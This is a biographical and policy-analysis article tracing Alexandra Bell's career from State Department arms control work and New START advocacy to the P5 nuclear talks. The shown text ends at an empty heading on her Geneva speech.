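# Alexandra Bell's career: from State Department arms control to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

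## Early career and the Senate vote on New START, to 2017

Alexandra Bell is an American nuclear policy specialist and former diplomat. Since 3 February 2025 she has led the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publisher founded in 1945 that covers nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies. The Bulletin also sets the Doomsday Clock, its yearly symbol of how close humanity is to a catastrophe of its own making. Before that Bell worked on nuclear weapons policy in Washington, with two spells at the State Department and four years of advocacy in between. Her posts, put together from the University of Colorado Boulder's *Meet Alexandra Bell* (2025) and older biographies:

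- **2001 to 2003:** Peace Corps volunteer in Jamaica
- **Between 2006 and 2010:** research assistant for nuclear policy at the Center for American Progress, then project manager at the Ploughshares Fund
- **2010 to 2017:** State Department, first as an adviser in the arms control bureau, later as Director for Strategic Outreach and senior adviser in the office of the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security
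- **March 2017 to January 2021:** Senior Policy Director at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and its sister organisation, the Council for a Livable World
- **January 2021 to 2025:** Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for nuclear affairs
- **Since 3 February 2025:** president and chief executive of the Bulletin

### Arms control, the NPT and the two-thirds rule

Arms control means limiting, by agreement, weapons that the parties continue to own. It requires less of them than disarmament, but neither side wants to cut its forces and then find that the other did not. Treaty parties therefore check each other's compliance through inspections, data exchanges and other means, which are together called verification. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but finding out how many warheads are on the missile inside requires on-site inspection.

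The wider bargain behind such agreements is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a commitment to pursue disarmament. Governments without nuclear weapons tend to judge that commitment by what the United States and Russia do, because those two countries own most of the world's warheads.

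Under the Constitution, a US president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all hundred are present, that means 67 must consent and 34 can block the treaty. The Senate gives "advice and consent" and the president then ratifies, as Rose Gottemoeller pointed out in *Briefing on New START With the Russian Federation Via Teleconference* (2010). She was the chief US negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. Some treaties face more opposition than is needed to block them. In 1999 most of the senators who voted opposed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an agreement to end all nuclear test explosions, which would come up again in Bell's work some years later.

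### Route into the field

Bell double-majored in history and Peace, War and Defense at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Meet Alexandra Bell, Senior Policy Director* (2020). She then spent two years in southwest Jamaica with the Peace Corps. In May 2006 she earned a master's degree in international affairs from the New School in New York. She recalled in the Milano School's *Alexandra Bell, IA Alumna, Discusses State Job* that her thesis was on biological weapons.

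She moved to Washington for a job that fell through. In the same interview she called this the best thing that could have happened, because it led her to a think tank and to the nonproliferation policy team of Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. She thought that without them she would never have become a political appointee, an official whom an administration chooses and who normally leaves with it.

Bell moved from the think tank, the Center for American Progress, to the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that makes grants for work on peace and security and was then setting up a Washington office. Interviewed for Ploughshares' *Raising Awareness and Building Community is Key to Reducing Nuclear Threat*, she remembered working from a kitchen stool before the furniture arrived, with her computer on a counter and her feet in a cabinet.

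Bell explained her thinking at the time most clearly in *Turkey's Nuclear Crossroads*, a Ploughshares article she wrote after a study trip to Turkey. Obama had announced the aim of a world without nuclear weapons in a speech in Prague on 5 April 2009. As an early step towards it, Bell proposed removing the tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant for the battlefield, that NATO had placed in five member countries. Turkey held an estimated 50 to 90 of them. She had gathered from polls that Turks would happily give them up, but most of those she met answered questions about disarmament quite differently once Iran came up. A senior Foreign Ministry official told her that if Iran acquired a bomb, Turkey would do the same immediately.

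Bell concluded that cutting existing stockpiles and stopping new weapons programmes had to happen together, because countries like Turkey would not feel safe with cuts alone. That seems right, but one official's remark is weak evidence for the "cascade of proliferation" she thought it confirmed.

### What New START required

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, after about a year of negotiation. It replaced the START treaty of 1991, which had allowed each side 6,000 "accountable" warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, by the figures in Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next*, and which had run out in December 2009. The new treaty set three limits for each country:

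- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads
- 700 deployed delivery vehicles, meaning long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, counting deployed and non-deployed ones together

The size of this cut depends on the baseline. In *The Case for New START Ratification* (2010), Ellen Tauscher, then Under Secretary of State for arms control, put it at 30 percent below the maximum in the Moscow Treaty, the US-Russian agreement of 2002. But that treaty's limit was a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, and the cut is about 9 percent from the bottom of the range. New START's counting rules loosened the limit a little more, because they counted the actual warheads on missiles but counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Tauscher defended this as a compromise, since neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day but the bombers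 could still deliver them.

Gottemoeller called the treaty a modest and transitional step. She strongly emphasized verification, which had lapsed with the old START treaty a year earlier. After exchanging ratification documents, the two governments would have 45 days to trade data on their missiles, submarines and bombers, and inspections could begin after 60 days. From then on they would have to provide new data every six months, notifications, exhibitions of weapons, and access for inspectors to both deployed and non-deployed systems. They also agreed to share telemetry, the flight data that a missile broadcasts during a test, from up to five launches a year. This was included for transparency, and Tauscher conceded that nobody needed it to check the treaty's limits.

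The treaty took effect in February 2011. The two governments extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

### The objections and the vote

The administration sent the treaty to the Senate in mid-May 2010. Eighteen hearings followed, and officials answered nearly a thousand written questions. Tauscher and Gottemoeller were advocating for the treaty and described the objections in their own terms. An opposing senator would surely have put some of them more sharply.

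Missile defence drew the loudest criticism. The treaty's preamble acknowledged a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia had issued a separate statement tying its continued membership to restraint in American defences. Critics saw this as a limit on US missile defence. Tauscher answered that such a preamble was not new, that the Russian statement had no legal force, and that the United States would keep improving its defences as needed. She had the stronger legal argument, but it did not address the political concern a critic could still have, that a later president might hold back on defences to keep Russia in the treaty.

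Gottemoeller said that in the last week of debate, senators also talked a good deal about which side was giving anything up. Russia's older missiles were wearing out, and it was already below the limit of 700 delivery vehicles, while the United States still had adjustments to make. She replied that Russia was starting to modernise, so a firm ceiling was worth having even if Russia was already below it. She added that the warhead limit would force both sides to take weapons out of service.

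New START did not cover tactical nuclear weapons, of which Russia had more than the United States. The administration promised to address them next, and the Senate's resolution asked the president to seek talks within a year. Russia had long insisted that, before any such talks, the United States withdraw its own tactical weapons from Europe, the same weapons Bell had gone to Turkey to ask about.

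The last dispute was over money. Some senators wanted assurance that the weapons the United States kept would work, and the administration offered to spend much more on the stockpile. A reporter at Gottemoeller's briefing put the cost of modernisation at 85 billion dollars over ten years and described the spending as a way to win Republican votes. The reporter also relayed an opposing complaint that the country was pricing itself out of future arms control.

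The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in September by 14 votes to 4. Gottemoeller wanted to go straight to the full Senate, but the November elections intervened. Democrats also lost seats in those elections, so a vote in the new year would have needed more Republicans than a vote in December. The treaty therefore went to the floor in the short session before the new senators arrived. On 22 December 2010 the Senate consented by 71 votes to 26, six more than the 65 needed for a two-thirds majority. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty.

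Outside groups claimed some of the credit for the ratification. In *New Security Consensus Trumps Politics with New START Ratification* (2010), the Ploughshares Fund's statement on the day of the vote, executive director Naila Bolus praised a coalition of retired officers, security experts from both parties, religious communities and concerned citizens. Bell, her former employee, was by then working on the vote from inside the government.

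### Bell's part in it

Bell joined the State Department in 2010. Her biographies leave out the month, which is a pity, because the negotiators finished in April and it would settle whether she could have had anything to do with the talks. The Milano School gives her post as "public and congressional affairs advisor" in the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, which Gottemoeller headed. The title is no help with the date either. The bureau took that name only in October 2010, as Robert Golan-Vilella reported in *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*, when the department gathered arms control policy and verification into one place. (Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican, had objected that the people who negotiate treaties should not sit with the people who verify them.)

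Bell told the Milano School that she hardly slept during the nine days the treaty was on the Senate floor, and that she watched enough of C-SPAN, the channel that televises Congress, to set some sort of record. She told Laicie Heeley of the foreign policy outlet Inkstick Media that the State Department was trying to work out how senators intended to vote when at least two Republicans announced on Twitter that they would support the treaty. Bell called the department's war room with the news, and her colleagues asked which news outlets were reporting it. When she said that none were and that the senators had tweeted it themselves, her colleagues asked who had verified it.

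The story shows her role fairly precisely. She followed senators' positions and passed them up to the people running the campaign, which fits her title but not the hosts' claim in The Burn Bag Podcast's *The Nuclear Threshold* that she has "experience negotiating the New START Treaty". Bell told the Milano School that she was on the team working to secure ratification and was grateful to have been "even a small part of that effort". In a 2025 interview, reposted on Portside as *It's 89 Seconds Until Doomsday and Her First Day on the Job*, a *New York Times* reporter similarly wrote that she "was involved in securing ratification".

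Her job in the bureau is well documented, since the State Department's magazine listed her as an adviser there six months after the vote. She is the only source for the nine sleepless days and the call to the war room, and most of the short biographies read like text that she or her employers supplied. There is no particular reason to doubt any of it. It is unclear whether her work changed any votes, and she has not claimed that it did.

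### The next steps, and outreach to 2017

In June 2011, Bell and Erin Harbaugh, a public affairs specialist in the neighbouring nonproliferation bureau, wrote a magazine piece, *Nuclear Mission*, telling State Department colleagues what the arms control bureaus were doing to carry out Obama's Prague speech. They listed what the administration had finished in 2010: New START, a summit at which 47 nations pledged to secure nuclear materials, and an NPT review conference that ended with an agreed plan of action. Next, they wanted talks with Russia on further cuts that would this time include tactical and stored weapons, Senate approval of the test ban treaty, and a new treaty to end production of the material for bombs. They warned that the whole programme might take decades.

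The in-house article is cheerful and does not assess the odds of success. The items on its list made little progress. Bell later told Ploughshares that she put her head down on the conference table when she learned, while still at the State Department, that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement that had banned a whole class of missiles. She said that after New START there had been "a path ahead" towards dealing with tactical weapons. In her 2025 interviews, she still named the test ban and the ban on bomb material as unfinished business.

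By August 2014 Bell was Director for Strategic Outreach in the office of Gottemoeller, who had by then become Under Secretary. Bell told the Milano School that her job covered congressional affairs, press relations, speechwriting, meetings with religious and non-governmental groups, and some work to encourage women and girls to enter science and engineering.

The outreach included a yearly conference called Generation Prague, which the department had held since 2010 for students and young professionals. In Kelsey Davenport's *State Dept. Targets 'Generation Prague'*, Bell explained that many of the experts who had built the existing treaties were close to retirement, and the department wanted to recruit their replacements. Bell also thought that people born after the Cold War saw nuclear weapons "through a completely different lens". She and her colleagues invited working-level officials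 as well as famous ones, so that the audience could see how policy gets made at every level.

Participants told Davenport that they liked the conferences, but one of them, Shane Mason of the Stimson Center, a think tank, raised a problem that a conference could do little to solve. He said the barriers to a career at the State Department could seem "pretty insurmountable", and that young people would not stay in a field where they could not find jobs. The event kept its name until 2015 and later became the James Timbie Forum on Arms Control and Nonproliferation at the Elliott School of International Affairs.

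The other large effort was for the test ban treaty. Gottemoeller made the case for it around the country, to audiences outside Washington. In October 2015 she lectured in Fairbanks, Alaska, and visited a university centre that monitors the world for nuclear explosions. Rod Boyce's *U.S. undersecretary to talk on nuclear test ban* (2015) announced the trip. A week later she set off for Denver, Colorado Springs, Palo Alto, Salt Lake City and Provo, according to the U.S. State Department's *Under Secretary Rose Gottemoeller Travels to Colorado, California and Utah* (2015). In Denver she was to speak to students about the treaty and to the local World Affairs Council about Russia.

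Hill Air Force Base's *Younger people may be key to nuclear arms control* reports that she told students at Weber State University in Utah that the United States already learned more from computer simulation than from live tests, and that a ban would put "speed bumps" in the way of countries such as North Korea. In February 2016 she visited New Mexico, and both of the state's senators publicly supported ratification in a newspaper article about the visit, according to the Arms Control Association. Bell described her job as handling speeches and press for tours like these, but it is unknown how much she wrote for this one or how much of it she travelled with.

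Two supportive senators were far fewer than the 67 needed to approve the test ban, and Obama left office without a Senate vote on it. Bell's appointment also ended in 2017. Sources differ on her last title. The Cipher Brief lists it as Director for Strategic Outreach, while Just Security's *Alexandra Bell* lists it as senior adviser to the Under Secretary. Both jobs were in the same office, and she may have held both titles at once. In March 2017 she started at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

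## Campaigning to extend New START from outside government, 2017 to 2021

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation shares its Washington office and its goals with the Council for a Livable World. The Center, founded in 1980, describes itself as a nonpartisan charity for research and public education. The Council is the political arm, which lobbies, endorses candidates and raises money for them. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, founded it in 1962 because he thought reason and campaign money together might move Congress, though neither would alone. The Council says it raised about $1.5 million for candidates in the 2020 elections. It also lists the ratification of New START among its achievements, so Bell was joining people who already had a stake in the treaty.

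John Tierney, the former congressman who ran both groups, called Bell, the Senior Policy Director, their "chief policy expert". In the Council for a Livable World's *Statement on the Appointment of Alexandra Bell* (2021), he credited her with strengthening their position on Capitol Hill, guiding dozens of young staff members and giving reporters hundreds of chances to avoid "marticles", presumably articles that quote only men. She also wrote for policy magazines and met foreign experts for unofficial talks.

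Bell's press work is easy to find because the Center reposted her quotes, but her work with Congress is less well documented. A House subcommittee heard from four outside experts on the treaty's future in July 2019, and Bell was not among them (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Russia and Arms Control*, 2019).

### The end of the INF Treaty

In October 2018, Bell and Futter published *Reports of the Death of Arms Control Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, which rejected the fatalism then common in their field. Four months later, the United States announced that it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

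Hardly anyone in Washington disputed that Russia had broken the INF Treaty by deploying a banned cruise missile, but they disagreed about how to respond. Adam Kinzinger, the senior Republican at the House hearing, supported withdrawal because Russia was clearly violating the treaty. Thomas Countryman, a former State Department official, told the same hearing that withdrawal was justifiable, but that "justifiable is not the same thing as smart", since the administration had no plan for getting Russia to remove the missiles.

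Bell agreed with Countryman. In the Center's *The INF Treaty Is Dead. Is New START Next?* (2019), she said the world was not safer with Russia under "absolutely zero constraints" on building such missiles. That August the United States tested a missile of its own. In the Center's *U.S. Conducts First Missile Test Since Trashing INF Treaty* (2019), she said that if Russia now tested one and the United States responded, "that's how escalation starts".

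Her argument is incomplete because Russia was already building the missiles, so the treaty mostly constrained the side that obeyed it. The best case for her view is probably that the treaty may still have limited how many Russia deployed, since a large deployment is harder to hide than a small one. But that doesn't address China, which had never joined the treaty and, by the Trump administration's count, had built more than 1,200 missiles of this kind.

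### The case for holding out

New START was now the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces. It was due to lapse on 5 February 2021, but the two governments could extend it by up to five years. The Senate had approved that option as part of the treaty in 2010, so an extension needed no new vote. Madelyn Creedon, another former official at the House hearing, said Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin "just have to say yes".

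The Trump administration wanted more in return. Its fullest spokesman was Marshall Billingslea, who became special envoy for arms control in April 2020 and set out his case the next month at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. The transcript is Morrison's *Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (2020). He made four arguments:

- **China:** US intelligence expected China at least to double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. A treaty with Russia alone would let that happen unchecked.
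- **Uncovered Russian weapons:** Russia had thousands of shorter-range warheads outside the treaty, and was modernising them.
- **Verification:** Russia did not have to share flight data on its new missiles under development, and inspectors had to wait too long before reaching a site.
- **Leverage:** Russia badly wanted the extension, so the United States should get something for it.

The strongest complaint was about the weapons the treaty didn't cover. In *Arms Control and the New START Treaty* (2020), Billingslea said that the Obama administration had negotiated limits that left out 60 percent of Russia's arsenal, and that the uncovered share had grown since. The Senate had asked for talks on those weapons in 2010, but ten years later there was still no agreement. Two of Russia's newer long-range systems, Sarmat and Avangard, were less of a problem than they sounded, because Russia had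 already said they would count under the treaty.

He was much less convincing when he called the treaty "pure folly" on verification. By mid-2019, the two countries had carried out nearly 300 inspections and exchanged more than 18,000 notifications. General John Hyten, who commanded US nuclear forces, had told Congress he was a "big supporter" of the treaty. Even the Obama administration had conceded that flight data wasn't needed to check the treaty's limits.

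### Bell's replies

Bell had given her main answers a year earlier, when Trump ordered his officials to seek new agreements with Russia and China. In the Center's *Multilateral Arms Control Is a Worthy Goal* (2019), she called the ambition laudable but said extending New START had to come first. The United States and Russia held over 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, and China would be quick to point out that its arsenal was only about a twentieth the size.

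Billingslea was worried about the growth of China's arsenal, which these figures don't show, but that growth was not going to close the gap soon. If China doubled its stockpile while the United States and Russia kept theirs the same size, China's would go from about a twentieth the size of each of theirs to about a tenth. *The Arms Control Landscape* (2019), the Hudson Institute's record of the speech that Billingslea took his forecast from, also put China's arsenal far below Russia's, but called its growth a concern.

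Bell's better argument was that negotiating arms control with China would take time. Washington had almost 50 years of practice negotiating with Moscow and very little with Beijing. In *Nuclear Issues, Part 1* (2020), a podcast debate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, she doubted that the State Department had enough translators who knew the Chinese side of the subject. She also pointed out that China would want something in return and that nobody seemed to have decided what to offer.

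Billingslea rather proved her point a month later. Asked what the United States had that China wanted, he said he was "less interested in what China wants" than in what it needed to do, and suggested that sitting down with the two largest nuclear powers would bring it the status of a great power. China kept refusing. By August 2020 he no longer insisted that it take part before an extension, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, and asked only that the next treaty leave a path for it to join. (The demand came back in 2026.)

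She also argued that without the treaty the United States would lose its "real-time view" of Russia's strategic forces and have to plan its own with worse information. In the Center's *Trump Delays New START Treaty Decision* (2020), she called the treaty a "life preserver" rather than leverage, and said one should never gamble with something one cannot do without. The view was by then narrower than she made it sound, because the pandemic had stopped inspections early that year. Data exchanges and notifications did not require travel, but they too would have ended if the treaty had lapsed.

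### Short extensions and the warhead freeze

Bell's opponent on the podcast, Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute, took a more careful position than Billingslea. She did not want to leave New START or make its extension depend on China. She wanted to use the remaining months to press Russia on its tactical weapons, of which it had about ten times as many as the United States, and then perhaps extend the treaty for one year once the talks were going well.

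Bell answered that Russian contacts had told her they might discuss tactical weapons, but only alongside things they cared about, such as US missile defence. Until Washington was ready to trade on those, she saw no sense in giving up the limits on long-range weapons. This is a good argument against letting the treaty expire, but Heinrichs was not prepared to do that, and it does not clearly show why a one-year extension would have been a mistake. Bell was right, at least, that Washington was not ready to trade on missile defence. Billingslea said that he did not foresee any limits on it and could not imagine a Russian offer good enough to change Trump's mind.

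The events of that autumn partly support both sides. In October 2020 the two governments discussed a one-year extension together with a one-year freeze on all their warheads, including tactical ones. Billingslea said that Putin had publicly accepted such a cap and that no earlier administration had achieved this. If so, holding out won a concession without any trade on missile defence. But Russia denied that there was an agreement and, as Reif and Bugos recount in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years* (2021), refused to define a warhead, declare its stockpile or plan how to verify the freeze. Billingslea himself called a freeze without those elements "fake".

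Bell thought the rush had come far too late. She told the *Guardian*, in a comment reposted in the Center's *Nuclear arms talks spiral into confusion as Russia rejects US 'delusion'* (2020), that the administration had spent months saying there was plenty of time. Billingslea had indeed said in May that there would be "plenty of time" to look at the options.

### Allies and the nuclear umbrella

Bell also argued that US allies wanted the extension and that ignoring them was dangerous. She had made a broader version of this argument in a May 2019 article with her colleague Abigail Stowe-Thurston, which the Center reposted as *The US Should Be Strengthening Deterrence. The Opposite Is Happening* (2019). The article was about extended deterrence, the American promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Trump had just complained at a rally about the cost of defending a rich country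 that probably did not like the United States much, almost certainly South Korea. Bell and Stowe-Thurston wrote that trust takes a long time to build and can vanish in an instant, and that the president was undermining the alliances when Washington might have been debating no first use, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

On the podcast, Bell added that deterrence also rests on conventional forces, economic ties and "message discipline". She gave the example of Saudi Arabia, which had talked about getting a bomb if Iran did. When a reporter asked how the US would respond, the White House press secretary did not know whether there was a policy. Bell said her head almost exploded, because the policy was that nobody else gets nuclear weapons, "not even our friends". Heinrichs largely agreed with her on this point. She said Trump's remarks about allies made her more uncomfortable than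 anything else about his handling of nuclear security, and she did not want South Korea or Japan to conclude that they needed their own weapons.

### An article with Russian and Chinese experts

Bell conducted unofficial diplomacy through the Körber Strategic Stability Initiative, a project of a German foundation and a peace research institute in Hamburg that brought together arms control experts from several countries. Two other members were Andrey Baklitskiy, of the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, and Tong Zhao, of the Carnegie Endowment's China centre. In October 2020, the three of them published *To Reboot Arms Control, Start with Small Steps*, which offered three principles for future talks.

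The three experts wanted governments to decide what to negotiate before deciding who should take part. The United States was insisting on talks with Russia and China, China wanted Britain and France included, and Russia thought only bilateral talks were realistic for the time being. The experts proposed that the United States and Russia discuss long-range weapons, that China join them on missile defence and space, and that a wider group discuss new technologies.

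They also wanted agreements that allowed for unequal forces. China had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia but more land-based conventional missiles, so a future deal might cover both kinds. That approach at least gave China a reason to be interested, which the administration's proposal did not.

Their third principle was that governments should talk to each other rather than about each other, possibly with Germany as host. The Defense One article reflects its three-way authorship in spreading the blame evenly and never mentioning Russia's violation of the INF Treaty. It therefore offered no answer to readers who shared Billingslea's distrust of Russia.

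The article's practical proposals were modest. It called for governments to train more negotiators, reaffirm their moratorium on nuclear tests and, in the American and Chinese cases, ratify the test ban treaty. Most of its other proposals were for risk reduction, meaning measures short of disarmament that make nuclear war by miscalculation less likely. Russia and the United States already had a hotline and notified each other of missile launches, and Russia and China also exchanged launch notices. The article proposed extending such arrangements to all five nuclear-weapon states, and suggested starting in the existing talks among the five, which Bell would soon be working on for the government. (Bell had said in April that the United States had no hotline with China, but the article says it had one, less developed than the Russian link.)

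### Back to the State Department, and the extension

Bell became Deputy Assistant Secretary of State on 20 January 2021, the day Joe Biden took office. On 21 January the *Washington Post* reported that Biden would seek to extend New START for the full five years, and the White House confirmed it that day. Biden and Putin discussed the extension by telephone on 26 January. Each chamber of the Russian parliament approved it in less than a day, and Putin signed the law on 29 January. The governments completed the exchange of notes on 3 February, 14 days after Biden took office and two days before the treaty would have lapsed. Kinzinger had told the 2019 hearing that the only hope of an extension was with Trump, because Russia's ambassador had ruled out negotiating in the 16 days a new president would have before the treaty expired.

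There is no evidence that Bell brought about the extension. Biden had backed one during the campaign without saying for how long, and some of his advisers reportedly preferred less than five years. The choice of five years was public a day after she started work. She had publicly argued for an extension for years, as had former officials, allied governments and a few members of Congress from both parties.

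Most Republicans in Congress criticised the decision. Billingslea said that it "abandons all the leverage", and Senator Jim Risch predicted that Putin would have no reason to negotiate once he had his longer extension. Biden's officials said the five years would give them time for a wider agreement, and Bell had promised roughly the same, but no such agreement followed. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) notes that the two governments had negotiated no successor since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

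That seems to support Risch, but a one-year extension would have expired on 5 February 2022, less than three weeks before the invasion. Unless the two governments had agreed on a successor or a further extension by then, the limits themselves would have ended four years sooner than they did.

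## Deputy assistant secretary of state: nuclear talks and human control over launch decisions, 2021 to 2025

A deputy assistant secretary of state ranks below an assistant secretary, who runs a bureau, and an under secretary, who oversees several. The Senate must confirm the two higher officials but not a deputy, so Bell could start on Biden's first day. Early in 2021 the Arms Control Association reported that the administration had filled the deputies' posts in the department's two arms control bureaus but had not yet nominated anyone to lead either.

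OpenSanctions, a database that includes public officials, lists Bell's post as Deputy Assistant Secretary for Nuclear Affairs. Her bureau negotiated arms control agreements and checked whether other countries kept to them.

At the Center, Bell could tell reporters that a president was taking risks with a treaty. As an official, she presented positions the administration had settled on, so her speeches from these years are good evidence of US policy but not of her own opinion of it.

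Bell appears to have run the bureau from September 2021 to mid-March 2022, with one colleague filling in before her and another after. An undated biography from the European Leadership Network, a London security think tank, gives her title as Senior Bureau Official, which the State Department uses for the person who runs a bureau while it has no assistant secretary. On 2 July 2021, Biden nominated Mallory Stewart to lead the bureau, according to the Arms Control Association's *Key Arms Control Officials Confirmed*, but Stewart did not take over until April 2022.

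She was probably not acting assistant secretary in the legal sense. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal law lets only a few groups of people stand in for a Senate-confirmed official, and the title the department gave her does not indicate that status. The job could still involve major responsibilities. Thomas DiNanno, who held the same two titles in the bureau under Trump, led the 2020 negotiations with Russia on New START, according to the Lennart Meri Conference's *Thomas G. DiNanno*.

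Bell joined what was then the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. Global Security Review's *The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance Has Been Renamed* reports that it became the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability on 13 November 2023, with extended deterrence among its listed tasks. The Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* describes a 2025 plan to fold the bureau into its nonproliferation counterpart. DiNanno (2026), by then under secretary, told the Senate that the reorganisation had gone ahead the previous summer.

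### Russia stops inspections and China builds silos

The administration began with some hope of a wider agreement with Russia. In June 2021, Biden and Putin agreed to restart talks on strategic stability, roughly a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Bell did not lead the talks. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman and the new under secretary, Bonnie Jenkins, headed the US side at the September round, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*. Their Russian counterpart, Sergei Ryabkov, spoke afterwards of "many discords" and "only a few points of convergence". The two governments met once more, in January 2022, and the talks stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

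New START, which the two governments had extended a year earlier, kept working a little longer. Stewart gave the American account in Brookings' *Russia Suspends Its Participation in New START* (2023), a talk she delivered six days after Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023. Both governments had agreed to pause inspections during the pandemic, and that understanding lapsed in June 2022. In August, Russia refused to let inspectors back in. In late November, it canceled a meeting of the treaty's joint commission at the last minute, after both sides had exchanged delegation lists.

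Russia complained that its inspectors could not travel to the United States, and that the United States had not properly converted some submarine launchers and bombers it no longer counted under the treaty. Stewart answered that air routes were open and that no visa rule or sanction prevented the trips. She partly conceded the point about the launchers, saying the two sides had already identified a measure to settle Russia's concern. But the measure required Russian inspections in person, which Moscow was declining to carry out. Putin also cited the nuclear weapons of America's allies. Stewart pointed out that those weapons had existed when Russia signed the treaty and when it extended it.

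She was defending her government's case, but the last reply is hard to rebut. The war better explains the suspension, and Russia did little to hide this.

The suspension was partial. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits and continue announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States at first did little except ask Russia what it meant. Stewart said the United States remained in full compliance, was ready to host inspectors and would not reduce its support for Ukraine. The United States later responded by withholding its own treaty data. The inspections and data exchanges that Gottemoeller had emphasized in 2010 were over.

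China was a different problem because there were no talks to suspend. It had recently built hundreds of missile silos, and Jenkins said in May 2022 that the United States was struggling to get it to discuss even crisis management (Harvard Gazette, 2022). In Harvard Magazine's *Five Questions with Matthew Bunn*, the nuclear policy scholar said he expected China to have about 1,000 nuclear weapons within a few years.

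Two years after Jenkins's complaint, Stewart was still trying to get China to talk. China had proposed that the nuclear-weapon states sign a treaty not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. In the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), Stewart said she would gladly discuss the proposal but wanted to ask how it fitted with what China was building. She also wanted those talks to cover notices of missile tests, which China already exchanged with Russia. China had not taken up the offer.

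### Five governments in one room

That left the P5 Process, the talks among the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Jenkins said in January 2022 that Washington was using it alongside direct approaches to reach China, according to The Japan Times (2022).

Britain's defence secretary had proposed the talks in 2008, and the five first met in London in September 2009. The chair rotates, and the group can do only what all five accept. In the early years China led the group's work on a glossary of nuclear terms, and in 2012 the Americans showed the others round the centre where the United States sends and receives treaty notifications, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Outsiders have long complained that the process is "secretive" or "opaque", as the former defence secretary who proposed it acknowledged in a foreword for the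 European Leadership Network (2020).

The high point of Bell's time in office came on 3 January 2022, when the leaders of all five countries declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the process slowed badly. The five met at the NPT review conference that August and briefly in October.

The United States chaired the first longer meeting, held in Dubai on 2 and 3 February 2023, on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Meet in Dubai*, noted that the experts met below ministerial level, but that each government sent people from its foreign ministry, defence ministry and armed forces. She took this as a sign that the governments were serious. They agreed to meet again but set no date, and less than three weeks later Putin suspended New START.

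They did meet again, in Cairo on 13 and 14 June 2023, and discussed risk reduction and their nuclear doctrines, the policies on when and why each might use the weapons. The American team came from the State Department, the Defense Department and the agency that looks after the warheads, according to Fox Business' *US organizes nuclear weapons meeting with China, Russia, France, UK*. Al-Monitor reported that the State Department praised the delegations' "professional approach" and the presence of defence officials. The department announced no agreement. A White House spokesman called the talks "a routine, continuing dialogue" in Cebu Daily News' *US convenes nuclear weapons meeting with China, France, Russia, UK*. That slightly understates their significance, since two of the five governments were on opposite sides of a war in Europe.

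The *New York Times* interview reposted on Portside says that Bell led the US delegation to the P5 Process during the last two years of the Biden administration. Read literally, that runs from January 2023 to January 2025 and takes in both of these meetings, plus three more that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies documents:

- **Riyadh, 29 February 2024**, with Russia in the chair
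- **Geneva, 23 July 2024**, again under Russia, alongside a preparatory meeting for the next NPT review conference
- **Dubai, 4 December 2024**, with China in the chair, on nuclear doctrines

There were other meetings. In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts' Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), a group of unofficial experts from the five countries counted five working-level meetings in the twelve months to December 2023.

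None of the announcements or news reports on the Dubai, Cairo, Riyadh and Geneva meetings names a delegation head, so the claim that Bell attended any particular one depends on the newspaper's general statement. The best supporting evidence is for Geneva, where she gave a speech two days after the meeting. As head of the delegation, she would have sat across from other officials and military officers, with no authority to change her government's position on the spot.

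Thomas Countryman, the former State Department official who had opposed leaving the INF Treaty without a plan, wrote in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that the consultations in these years had become less frequent, lower-level and less substantive, with "virtually no visible accomplishments". He also wrote that China treated its attendance as an adequate substitute for direct talks with the United States. If he is right, the process that Washington used to get around China's refusal also made it easier for China to keep refusing. There was still a case for attending to keep a channel open, since the five would otherwise have had no joint forum on nuclear risk, but no results support it.

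### The Geneva speech

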